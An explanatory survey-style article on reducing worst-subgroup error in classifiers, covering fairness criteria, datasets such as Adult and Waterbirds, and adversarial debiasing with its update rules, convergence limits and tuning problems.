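# Adversarial debiasing, fairness constraints and mixup for reducing worst-subgroup error in classifiers

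## Worst-subgroup error and where training can change it

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a loan applicant to "will repay" or "will default", or a chest X-ray to "enlarged heart" or "normal". Developers usually build one by machine learning, adjusting a model's numerical parameters until its answers agree with a set of labelled examples, and they usually judge it by its accuracy over all cases. A classifier with high overall accuracy can still fail badly on one part of the population. Research on this problem goes by names including algorithmic fairness, group robustness and subpopulation shift. Much of it concerns changes to training meant to help the people or cases with the worst results.

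The standard procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or ordinary training for short. Given *n* examples with inputs $x_i$ and true labels $y_i$, and a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, it looks for

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\,\frac{\ell_1(\theta)+\dots+\ell_n(\theta)}{n}$$

where $\ell_i(\theta)=\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$ is the loss on example *i*, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the true label. Nothing in this formula refers to subgroups. A subgroup is a part of the data that shares a sensitive attribute (sex, race, age, or in some image datasets the background), or that shares both the attribute and the true label. Women are a subgroup in the first sense, and women who earn more than $50,000 are one in the second. Collecting the terms of the sum by subgroup shows how ordinary training treats them:

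$$\frac{\ell_1(\theta)+\dots+\ell_n(\theta)}{n}=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in subgroup *g* and $L_g$ is their average loss. Each subgroup counts in proportion to its size.

Worst-subgroup error is a classifier's highest error rate on any subgroup, $\max_g P(\hat Y \neq Y \mid G = g)$, where $\hat Y$ is the prediction, $Y$ the true label and $G$ the subgroup. Many papers report its complement, worst-group accuracy. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write this as the minimum of the subgroup accuracies.

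Suppose a test set holds 900 cases from a large subgroup and 100 from a small one, and a classifier gets 5% of the large subgroup and 40% of the small one wrong. It makes 45 errors in the large subgroup and 40 in the small one, so its average error is only 8.5% despite the 40% error in the small subgroup. Ordinary training minimises average error, so it gains as much from cutting the large subgroup's error by one percentage point as from cutting the small subgroup's by nine, since either change removes nine errors. A change that prevented ten errors in the small subgroup but added eleven in the large one would lower the worst-subgroup error from 40% to 30%, but training that minimises the average would move away from it because the average would rise to 8.6%.

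Gaps of this size occur in practice. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched chest X-ray data for patient subgroups without relying on recorded attributes. Accuracy in detecting an enlarged heart ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the subgroups. Part of that spread may reflect differences in how common the condition was. But sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model detects, does not depend on prevalence in that way, and it ranged from 0.10 to 0.98.

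### Why one subgroup's error is high

A subgroup's error can be raised by at least four causes: few examples, a spurious correlation, noisier labels, and a task that is harder for that subgroup. Training can address some of these causes far more than others. Real datasets tend to mix them, so Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, decline to attribute the gaps in their seven image datasets to single causes.

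Scarcity is the most familiar explanation. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a way to think about it, splitting the expected error of each group *a* into three parts:

$$\bar\gamma_a = \bar N_a + \bar B_a + \bar V_a$$

The noise $\bar N_a$ reflects the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the available features. The statistical bias $\bar B_a$ comes from a model too rigid to represent that predictor. The variance $\bar V_a$ comes from the random selection of training examples, and it tends to be large when a group has few of them. Chen and colleagues model a group's error as $\alpha_a n_a^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a$, so more data shrinks the first term but not $\delta_a$. More data is the direct remedy, but regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training examples, can achieve part of the same reduction during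 training.

Scarcity probably explains less than people assume. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed growing shares of the disadvantaged group, up to all of it, from the training data of seven datasets and left the test data unchanged. This did less damage than the fairness literature had led them to expect. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) tested whether a subgroup's share of the data predicts how much the model's performance on that subgroup responds to a change in the training mix. The correlations were near zero in both a hospital dataset (0.06) and a set of skin-lesion images (−0.10). Uneven mixes can also do about as well as even ones. In a theoretical model by Pan and colleagues, equal subgroup shares gave an average subgroup accuracy of 0.921, and a tenth of all the mixes they tried, some far from even, reached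 at least 0.918.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. The standard demonstration is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. An ordinarily trained network classified the training images almost perfectly in all four combinations of bird and background. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst combination.

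Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, use a thought experiment to explain why. If the training set held only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the labels for "name the background" and "name the bird" would be identical. Only the exceptions distinguish the two tasks, and ordinary training gives them very little weight. Of the four causes, training can do the most about this one, because the information is already in the data and a different weighting can bring it out. The weighting has to be based on the right attribute. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a case where a spurious correlation involving one attribute opened a gap between subgroups defined by another, and only some ways of grouping the training data let the model unlearn the correlation. Success on Waterbirds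 also may not carry over fully to other datasets. Tan and colleagues found that many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, but that the same gains were harder to get on datasets of faces and skin conditions. They suspect that spurious backgrounds are an easier problem.

Labels can be wrong more often in one subgroup than in another, for instance when doctors underdiagnose a disease in women. How much this harms accuracy depends on whether the model can tell the subgroups apart. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) found that biased labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy when subgroup was hard to infer from the images. The model then learned one rule for everybody, and the unaffected subgroup's correct labels mostly offset the biased ones. When subgroup was easy to infer, the mislabelled subgroup lost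 more accuracy. Similarly, Ceccon and colleagues found, with mostly tabular data, that label bias did the most harm when combined with proxies, which are features that reveal the sensitive attribute indirectly.

Training can partly correct for bad labels if some clean ones are available. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) flipped up to 40% of the labels in one portion of the training data and used a second, clean portion to set each example's weight. Almost all the mislabelled minority examples received a weight close to zero, and worst-group accuracy barely fell. Label errors are harder to correct without clean data. Mislabelled and hard examples both tend to have high loss, so a method that gives high-loss examples more weight may amplify the errors. *GFLC* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which enforcing parity on noisy labels lowered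 accuracy for groups whose own labels were sound. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests corruption rates of up to 60% in minority subgroups and describes label errors concentrated there as a previously overlooked problem.

Finally, the available features may predict the outcome less well in one subgroup than in another. *Data-IQ* (2022) mentions prognostic models that predict risk well on average but do worse on particular cancer types, because patients with those cancers have more varied outcomes. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is a difference in noise. They prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalise the groups' expected errors without extra information or added bias or variance. Training can then only move errors around, so the remedy is to measure something new about the patients. Extra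 rows reduce variance but not a difference in noise, which helps to explain why advice about data collection can seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues often found that more data reduced the gaps between groups, whereas *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) found on US census data that larger datasets did not necessarily do so.

### Equality and improvement

Four criteria recur in this literature. In the formulas below, *A* is the sensitive attribute, with values 0 and 1, and a prediction of 1 is the positive answer.

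| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1)$ |
| Equalised odds | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1, Y=y)$ for $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ |
| Accuracy parity | $P(\hat Y=Y \mid A=0) = P(\hat Y=Y \mid A=1)$ |
| Worst-subgroup criterion | choose $\theta$ to minimise $\max_g L_g(\theta)$ |

Demographic parity means that a classifier gives positive predictions at the same rate in both groups, regardless of the true labels. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) objected that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, and that it rules out even a perfect predictor when the positive outcome is more common in one group. They proposed equalised odds instead, which requires both groups to have the same true positive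 rate and the same false positive rate, and which a perfect predictor always satisfies. If each subgroup combines the attribute with the true label, the subgroup error rates are the false positive and false negative rates of each group, so equalised odds means that two subgroups with the same label have the same error rate.

Demographic parity, equalised odds and accuracy parity all require rates to match across subgroups, but not at any particular level. Hardt and colleagues note that a predictor which gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalised odds. Such a predictor also satisfies demographic parity. In the example of the 1,000 cases, a developer could reach accuracy parity by making the classifier worse for the large subgroup until it also erred 40% of the time, an extreme case of what critics call levelling down. The worst-subgroup criterion is the only one of the four that requires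 improvement for the worst-off subgroup, and this change would not improve it because the maximum error would stay at 40%. A classifier with errors of 4% and 25% does better on this criterion and is better for both subgroups, although it fails accuracy parity by 21 points.

### Where each method acts

The network turns the input into a representation, an internal vector of numbers. A final layer turns the representation into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. During training, the loss measures how far the score is from the true label, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, divide fairness methods, as is usual, into those that change the data, those that change the training procedure, and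 those that adjust finished predictions.

Mixup changes the training examples but not the loss. It replaces them with weighted averages of two examples and, usually, of their labels. Tan and colleagues therefore class it as a data method, alongside resampling, even though the blending normally happens during training.

Adversarial debiasing acts on the classifier's representation or output. A second model, the adversary, is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from it, while the classifier is trained to make that prediction fail. The aim is a form of equality between groups. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, show that if the representation has the same distribution in every group, the classifier satisfies demographic parity. If the distributions match among cases with the same true label, it satisfies equalised odds. Neither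 condition limits how high the error of the worst-off subgroup can be.

Constraints, penalties and subgroup weights act on the loss. A constraint limits subgroup losses or rates, for example by keeping each subgroup's loss within a chosen distance of the mean of the subgroup losses. A penalty adds to the loss a term that grows with the difference between groups. Weights replace the shares $n_g/n$ in the average with other numbers, and Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) keeps shifting weight towards the subgroup with the highest loss.

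Post-processing methods adjust a trained model's predictions without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group on an existing classifier's scores, sometimes with randomization, so that the groups' error rates match. This requires no retraining, but it does require knowing each person's group when making a decision, whereas a model trained with Group DRO needs group labels only during training.

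### The datasets behind the numbers

Adult contains records of 48,842 people from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. ACSIncome, which Ding and colleagues built as a replacement, has the same task but covers 1,664,500 people surveyed in 2018. CelebA, introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labeled with 40 attributes. CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. Its labels cover 14 observations and were extracted by a program from the radiologists' written reports, according to *CheXpert* (2019). The remaining dataset, Waterbirds, is described above.

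In Adult, high accuracy for a group can hide a badly served subgroup within it. Ding and colleagues trained a standard model that was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. The income threshold is so high for both groups that "below $50,000" is nearly always correct. By Ceccon and colleagues' figures, 31% of the men in Adult and 11% of the women earn more than the threshold, so a classifier that predicted "below" for every woman would be right about 89% of the time but wrong about every high-earning woman. Whether women look well served therefore depends on whether the subgroups are also split by true label. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, a bound that Parikh and colleagues cite implies that the error rates for men and women add up to at least the difference in base rates, here about 20 percentage points.

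Waterbirds raises a similar difficulty, which affects comparisons between papers. Sagawa and colleagues score four subgroups, one for each combination of bird type and background, and report 60.0% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training. Tan and colleagues score only two, land background and water background, and report 84.2%. Their models and tuning also differ, but the grouping alone can produce a gap of about that size. For example, a classifier might be right on 99% of landbirds over land but only 60% of waterbirds over land. Because waterbirds make up roughly 22% of the test images on each background, its overall accuracy over land would be about 90%, which mostly hides the failure on waterbirds.

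Even the average accuracies can measure different things. The Waterbirds test set places each species equally often on both backgrounds, but Sagawa and colleagues reweight their average to match the skewed training data, in which the difficult combinations are rare. CelebA results also have to be compared carefully, because Sagawa and colleagues predict blond hair and score each combination of hair colour and gender, while Tan and colleagues predict wavy hair and compare scores for men and women.

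## Adversarial debiasing: training against a predictor of group membership

A classifier can still treat groups differently after the sensitive attribute is deleted from its inputs, because other features carry much of the same information. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, illustrate this with artificial data. Every case belongs to group $r=0$ or $r=1$, and a hidden quantity is one unit higher on average in group 1. The classifier receives $r$ and a noisy measurement $u$ of the hidden quantity, and predicts whether a second such measurement is above zero. Ordinary training gave a score of roughly $\sigma(0.7u+0.7r)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Deleting $r$ would leave a group difference, since $u$ also tends to be higher in group 1. Adversarial debiasing gave roughly $\sigma(0.6u-0.6r+0.6)$. The negative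 weight on $r$ cancels the difference in $u$, so the scores have the same distribution in both groups. This exact cancellation requires $r$ as an input.

The method comes from domain adaptation, the problem of training a model on one kind of data, such as synthetic images, for use on another, such as photographs. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, trained a network's internal features so that a second classifier could not tell which kind of data an input came from. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the idea to fairness, with groups of people in place of kinds of data. An encoder turns each input into a representation, a predictor estimates the label from it, and an adversary estimates the sensitive attribute from it. In simplified form, the objective is

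$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)-\lambda L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\phi)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters (encoder and predictor together), $\phi$ for the adversary's, and $\lambda$ for the weight on fairness. The adversary's parameters make its loss as small as possible, and the classifier's parameters keep that loss large. Without the task loss the problem would have a useless solution, a representation that is the same for everyone.

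Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, asked how much data the adversary needs. On the Adult dataset, 500 examples with known gender, 1.5% of the training data, had a significant effect on fairness in most cases, so the method is usable where an organisation knows the attribute for only a few people. Zhang and colleagues then moved the adversary from the representation to the classifier's output and changed the update rule.

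The older variant is still in use. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes it as the foundational strategy for removing group information from speech models. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) applies it to models that score job candidates from their biographies.

### One training step

Suppose the task is to predict high income and the sensitive attribute is sex. Each step of training then goes as follows.

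1. The classifier computes a score for every person in a small batch of examples.
2. The adversary takes those scores, or the representations behind them, and outputs a probability that each person is a woman.
3. The training procedure adjusts the adversary's parameters to lower its loss, so that its guesses improve.
4. The procedure adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the task loss and raise the adversary's loss.

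Edwards and Storkey alternate strictly between updating the adversary and updating the rest of the network. In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026), the adversary gets a set number of updates before each update of the classifier. The balance between the two matters because the classifier learns about group differences only through the adversary. Edwards and Storkey point out that the encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor. They sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below one such as 60%.

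Raff and Sylvester (2018), in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, explain why it can fail to penalise the whole network, adversary included, for guessing the attribute correctly instead of training the adversary to guess it. The shared layers could learn to identify the attribute very well, and the last layer could then reverse the answer. The guesses would all be wrong, but the classifier could still use the information. Step 3 prevents this because an adversary that keeps learning would soon undo the reversal.

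### Two update rules

Write $p=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{task}}$ for the gradient of the task loss and $q=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}$ for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the classifier's parameters. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so training normally steps the opposite way. With a step size of $\eta$, gradient reversal uses the update

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(p-\lambda q)$$

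while the adversary takes an ordinary step to reduce its own loss. (Where the adversary reads an internal layer, $q$ is zero for the layers after it, which simply learn the task.) Ganin and colleagues implement the rule with a layer placed between the representation and the adversary. When the network computes its predictions, this layer passes the numbers on unchanged. When gradients travel back from the adversary, it multiplies them by −1. Standard training software then does everything else.

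Ganin and colleagues raise $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1 because an untrained adversary gives mostly noise. They set $\lambda=2/(1+e^{-10s})-1$, where $s$ is the fraction of training completed, so $\lambda$ reaches about 0.76 a fifth of the way through training. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) also uses a scheduled coefficient.

Zhang and colleagues' rule has an extra term:

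$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\bigl(p-\operatorname{proj}_{q}p-\alpha q\bigr),\qquad \operatorname{proj}_{q}p=\frac{p\cdot q}{\lVert q\rVert^{2}}\,q$$

The projection is the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Subtracting it matters when the two losses fall in similar directions, as they do if information about sex helps to predict income. Suppose a model has two parameters, the task gradient is $p=(3,1)$, the adversary's gradient is $q=(1,0)$, and $\lambda=\alpha=1$. Gradient reversal moves the parameters in the direction $-p+q=(-2,-1)$. The first coordinate is negative, so the adversary's loss falls, although the reversal was meant to raise it. The projection is $(3,0)$, so Zhang and colleagues' rule moves the parameters in the direction $(1,-1)$, which raises the adversary's loss. In this example the task loss rises too, because the change in the first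 parameter raises it by more than the change in the second lowers it.

In general, a small step of gradient reversal changes the adversary's loss by about $\eta(\lambda\lVert q\rVert^2-p\cdot q)$, which can be negative. With the projection, the change is about $\eta\alpha\lVert q\rVert^2$, which is never negative. The last term, $\alpha q$, is still necessary because without it the classifier would never move to raise the adversary's loss, and random variation between batches would probably lower that loss despite the projection. The calculation assumes plain gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, so it holds only approximately in their experiments.

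### How the adversary's inputs set the criterion

The same procedure can aim at different kinds of equality, depending on what the adversary receives.

| Adversary's input | Cases used to train it | Criterion if the adversary learns nothing from the output |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output | All | Demographic parity |
| Classifier's output and true label | All | Equalised odds |
| Classifier's output | Only those with one chosen true label | Equal opportunity |

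Equal opportunity is a weaker form of equalised odds that requires equal error rates for only one value of the true label. In every row, "output" means the classifier's continuous score, because a yes-or-no answer would give no usable gradient.

If the adversary receives only the classifier's output, it can use any link between output and sex to lower its loss, even a link that comes from correct predictions. In the Adult test set that Zhang and colleagues used, men make up 85% of the high earners and 61% of everyone else, so even a perfect classifier's output would help the adversary predict sex. An adversary that also receives the true label can already use the link between income and sex. The output lowers its loss further only if it is linked to sex among people in the same true income class, which would violate equalised odds.

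Beutel and colleagues get a similar effect by choosing the adversary's training examples. When they trained it only on high earners, the gap between men and women shrank most for high earners, and training it only on low earners did the same for low earners. Training it on equal numbers of men and women improved fairness much more than using the dataset's own mix, which was 67% men, but it also reduced accuracy more.

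### Adversaries that read the representation

Training against an adversary that sees only a classifier's output protects only that output. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) consider an organisation that supplies data representations to other companies, which train classifiers on them. The organisation cannot control what those companies predict, so it needs a representation from which nobody can build a very unequal classifier. Their method, LAFTR, trains an encoder, a classifier, an adversary that predicts group membership from the representation, and optionally a decoder that reconstructs the input. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the true label.

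For demographic parity, the score that LAFTR's adversary maximises is

$$S(h)=P(h=0\mid A=0)+P(h=1\mid A=1)-1$$

where $h$ is the adversary's guess of the attribute $A$. Guessing at random scores 0 and perfect guessing scores 1. The highest score that any adversary could reach is an upper limit on the demographic parity gap of every classifier built on the representation. To see why, imagine a classifier that gives positive predictions to 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. An adversary could copy it and guess "group 1" whenever it says yes. That adversary would be right about 30% of group 1 and 90% of group 0, for a score of 0.2, which equals the classifier's gap. The best adversary scores at least as much. A similar argument covers equalised odds. The limit holds for the best possible adversary, however, and a developer has only the one that training produced. If that one is weak, its low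 score is false reassurance.

The score counts the two groups equally, whereas the usual cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the right answer, counts every case equally. Madras and colleagues show the difference with a representation that is a single bit, $Z$:

| | $A=0$ | $A=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Z=0$ | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| $Z=1$ | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Group 1 is only 5% of the population. An adversary trained with cross-entropy gives a 3% probability of group 1 when $Z=0$ and 40% when $Z=1$. Both are below one half, so it always guesses group 0, and $S$ is zero. An adversary that guesses $A=Z$ scores $0.92/0.95+0.02/0.05-1\approx0.37$, because $Z$ is 1 for 40% of group 1 and 3% of group 0. Some signal still reaches the encoder from the cross-entropy adversary, because its average loss is about 0.17, against 0.20 for an adversary that ignores $Z$. Imbalance weakens the signal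 in this example, which fits Beutel and colleagues' finding that equal numbers of men and women made the adversary more effective.

Madras and colleagues tested transfer on insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the sensitive attribute. They trained an encoder, froze it, and trained ordinary classifiers on its representations for ten new tasks, each predicting whether a patient had filed a claim for a particular condition. LAFTR had the smallest equalised odds gap on seven of the ten tasks, compared with four alternatives. An adversary given only the output and the true label did about as well as an ordinary fairness penalty. LAFTR's smaller gaps are an advantage when other people will reuse the representation, but they do not show that a developer with a single classifier should prefer an adversary on the representation.

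The developer of a deep network also has to choose which layer the adversary reads. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tried three positions in a network that recognises objects in photographs of people. They measured how much better a separate model could guess a person's gender from the network's predictions than from true labels with random errors added to match the network's quality. This excess was 9.9 percentage points with ordinary training, and it fell to 8.0 with the adversary at the image itself, 6.5 at an intermediate layer and 4.6 at the last convolutional layer. The F1 score, a measure of recognition quality, fell from 53.8 with ordinary training to 52.5 with the adversary at the last convolutional layer. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary before connecting it to the network and gave it equal numbers of men and women in each batch.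 These results measure how much the predictions reveal about gender, not the error rate for either gender.

When the adversary reads the representation, the method is also less selective about what it removes. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* notes that the adversarial term penalizes all information about the sensitive attribute, whether it is a spurious shortcut or a legitimate clinical signal.

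### What the convergence result covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the adversary ends up gaining nothing from the classifier's output. Let $\theta_0$ be parameters with which the classifier gives everyone the same output, and $\phi_0$ the best adversary that ignores the output. The result assumes that $L_{\text{adv}}$ is convex in $\phi$ and concave in $\theta$, and that training converges to some $\theta^*$ and $\phi^*$. Then

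$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*,\phi^*)=L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*,\phi_0)$$

The proof shows that the left-hand side cannot exceed the right-hand side, because the adversary's parameters would then still be moving towards $\phi_0$. It also cannot be lower than the adversary's loss against the constant classifier $\theta_0$, because the classifier's parameters would then still be moving towards $\theta_0$. No adversary does better than $\phi_0$ against a constant classifier, so the two bounds are equal. Two further results show that if even the best possible adversary gains nothing from the classifier's output, the classifier satisfies demographic parity, or equalised odds if the adversary also has the true label.

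Both halves of the proof depend on the loss being convex, or bowl-shaped, so that training can stop only at the lowest point. A neural network's loss has many valleys and flat stretches because the network multiplies the parameters of one layer by those of the next. Training can therefore stop in one valley even though other parameters would do better. An adversary stuck in this way may find no group information even though plenty remains. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most uses of neural networks do not meet their assumptions. *FairITR* (2026), which uses adversarial debiasing to help choose treatments for individual patients, acknowledges the same about its own guarantee. As a safeguard, it penalizes covariance between the model's outputs and the sensitive attribute, which narrows the difference between the groups' average outputs.

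The result also assumes that training converges, which is a strong assumption under this update rule. The vector $p-\operatorname{proj}_q p$ is perpendicular to $q$, so the update can be zero only if $q$ and $p$ are both zero. Ordinary training also stops where the task gradient $p$ is zero. If the ordinarily trained model is unfair and the task loss has a single minimum, the classifier therefore has no fair point to converge to, and with a fixed step size its weights would keep changing. In practice, developers shrink the steps or stop training at a chosen point.

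### The Adult experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested equalised odds on Adult, with logistic regression as the classifier and a small adversary that received the score and the true label. They trained the classifier once normally and once with the adversary. Their confusion matrices, which count right and wrong predictions for each sex and income class, give these errors on the test set:

| Subgroup | People | Errors, ordinary training | Errors, adversarial debiasing |
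|---|---|---|---|
| Women, low income | 4,831 | 120 (2.5%) | 313 (6.5%) |
| Women, high income | 590 | 265 (44.9%) | 263 (44.6%) |
| Men, low income | 7,604 | 697 (9.2%) | 533 (7.0%) |
| Men, high income | 3,256 | 1,194 (36.7%) | 1,416 (43.5%) |
| All women | 5,421 | 385 (7.1%) | 576 (10.6%) |
| All men | 10,860 | 1,891 (17.4%) | 1,949 (17.9%) |
| Everyone | 16,281 | 2,276 (14.0%) | 2,525 (15.5%) |

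The method worked by its own criterion. The gap in false positive rates (errors on people with low incomes) fell from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in false negative rates (errors on people with high incomes) fell from 8.2 points to 1.1. Neither remaining gap is statistically significant, although with only 590 high-earning women the test could easily miss a gap of a few points. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a small effect.

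Adversarial debiasing did little or nothing for the worst-served subgroup, whether subgroups are defined by sex alone or by sex and income. By sex alone, men had the higher error rate, and it rose from 17.4% to 17.9%, while women's rose from 7.1% to 10.6%. By sex and income, high-earning women had the worst results. The debiased classifier made two fewer errors among the 590 of them, which is too small a change to be meaningful when comparing two single runs. The gap between high-earning men and women narrowed almost entirely because the classifier got 222 more men wrong. Among low earners, the method raised the error rate for women and lowered it for men until the two rates met. Low-earning men were the only subgroup with a clear improvement, and they were not badly served to begin with.

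This is largely levelling down, and the objective does not specifically discourage it. The adversary's loss depends on how much the output reveals about sex, so making 222 more errors among men can work as well as correcting errors among women. The task loss penalizes additional errors but gives little weight to high-earning women, who are under 4% of the test set.

The people affected by a classifier may care about more than its error rates. If a positive prediction brings a benefit such as a loan, the 193 additional low-earning women whom the classifier wrongly placed in the high-income class may benefit. The share of women who received a positive prediction rose from 8.2% to 11.8%, while the share of men fell from 25.4% to 21.9%. Someone who cares about access to the benefit could count this as progress, even though worst-subgroup error stayed about the same.

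### Difficulties in tuning

Zhang and colleagues report that their first version for the Adult experiment ran into local minima and often produced models closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. Increasing the adversarial weight during training helped. They set $\alpha=\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ and, to avoid divergence, made the classifier's step size proportional to $1/t$. After 10,000 steps, the adversarial term has 100 times its initial weight relative to the task, but the product of weight and step size has shrunk to a hundredth of its initial value. They also designed the adversary so that setting one of the adversary's parameters to zero could not make it ignore the classifier's score, a local minimum that might have been hard to escape. Even so, they call the method "hard to get right and often touchy", because poor settings quickly make it diverge.

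Other developers report similar trouble. Madras and colleagues attribute uneven results in part of their Adult experiment to the instability of adversarial training. The open-source library Fairlearn implements Zhang and colleagues' rule, and its user guide, *Adversarial Mitigation*, warns that such methods can be difficult to train. Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* advises developers to train slowly, keep the two losses balanced and track accuracy on validation data.

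A weight that is too low leaves the bias in place. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025), which adapts the method to remove prediction errors correlated with a variable of interest, found that with a low $\alpha$ the model only minimised its prediction error. A weight that is too high can destroy the classifier, and this may not show in the fairness figures. Raff and Sylvester used gradient reversal with $\lambda=100$ on Adult and reported 75.4% accuracy, a demographic parity gap of 0.0000, and a perfect 1.0000 on their measure of whether similar people receive the same prediction. A classifier that predicts "low income" for everyone would produce both fairness figures, and it would be right about 76% of the time on Zhang and colleagues' test set. Raff and Sylvester present the result as a gain of five points over ordinary training, but their ordinary network reached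 only 70.2%, less than a constant prediction would. They kept the stage of training with the smallest gap on validation data, a rule that favours constant predictions.

A recent rerun on Adult got much worse results than the original experiment. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports 81.6% accuracy for adversarial debiasing, with an average equalised odds gap of 14.2 percentage points and large differences between runs. The paper's own penalty reached 83.0% accuracy with a gap of 2.4 points. Developers of a competing method have less reason to tune the adversary carefully, so the comparison may understate how well adversarial debiasing can perform. Still, it suggests that Zhang and colleagues' near-equality depends on tuning that others may not reproduce.

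## What removing group information does to the worst-served subgroup

In the Adult experiment, adversarial debiasing nearly equalised the error rates of men and women but left high-earning women with about as many errors as before. Supporters of the method could argue that the adversary removed too little information about sex. Whether they are right depends on how much group information adversarial training removes and whether removing it helps the worst-served subgroup.

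### Information that survives the adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested removal on Twitter messages. Their networks predicted either a message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The sensitive attribute was the author's race (which a program inferred from location and wording), gender or age. Each dataset was balanced, so random guessing would be right half the time.

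Elazar and Goldberg trained each network against an adversary with gradient reversal. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to guess the attribute from the finished representations. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and learned from the same messages. In the sentiment task, the adversary guessed race with 49.0% accuracy after 50 passes through the data, which looks like complete removal. The attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on messages that had played no part in the adversarial training. The other tasks gave similar results, with every adversary close to 50%:

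| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender and age, the attacker kept most of its advantage over guessing. Larger adversaries, heavier adversarial weights and several adversaries at once each helped in some settings, but none removed all the group information. With five adversaries, the attacker's accuracy fell to 54.8% on sentiment and race, but with ten the network could not learn the task at all. When race was correlated with sentiment in the training data, larger adversaries increased the attacker's accuracy, from 60.6% after the network was trained against the standard adversary to between 63.8% and 69.4% after it was trained against the larger ones.

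An adversary's failure is weak evidence of removal, partly because the encoder keeps changing during training. Each update makes the adversary's current weights less successful, and the encoder can do this by storing the information in a form those weights don't detect. An attacker trained on a frozen representation can learn to detect that form because it no longer changes. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the attacker and the adversary had the same architecture, so greater capacity can't explain the attacker's success. The attacker could also recover the attributes from the messages used to train the encoder, so the problem was not limited to new messages.

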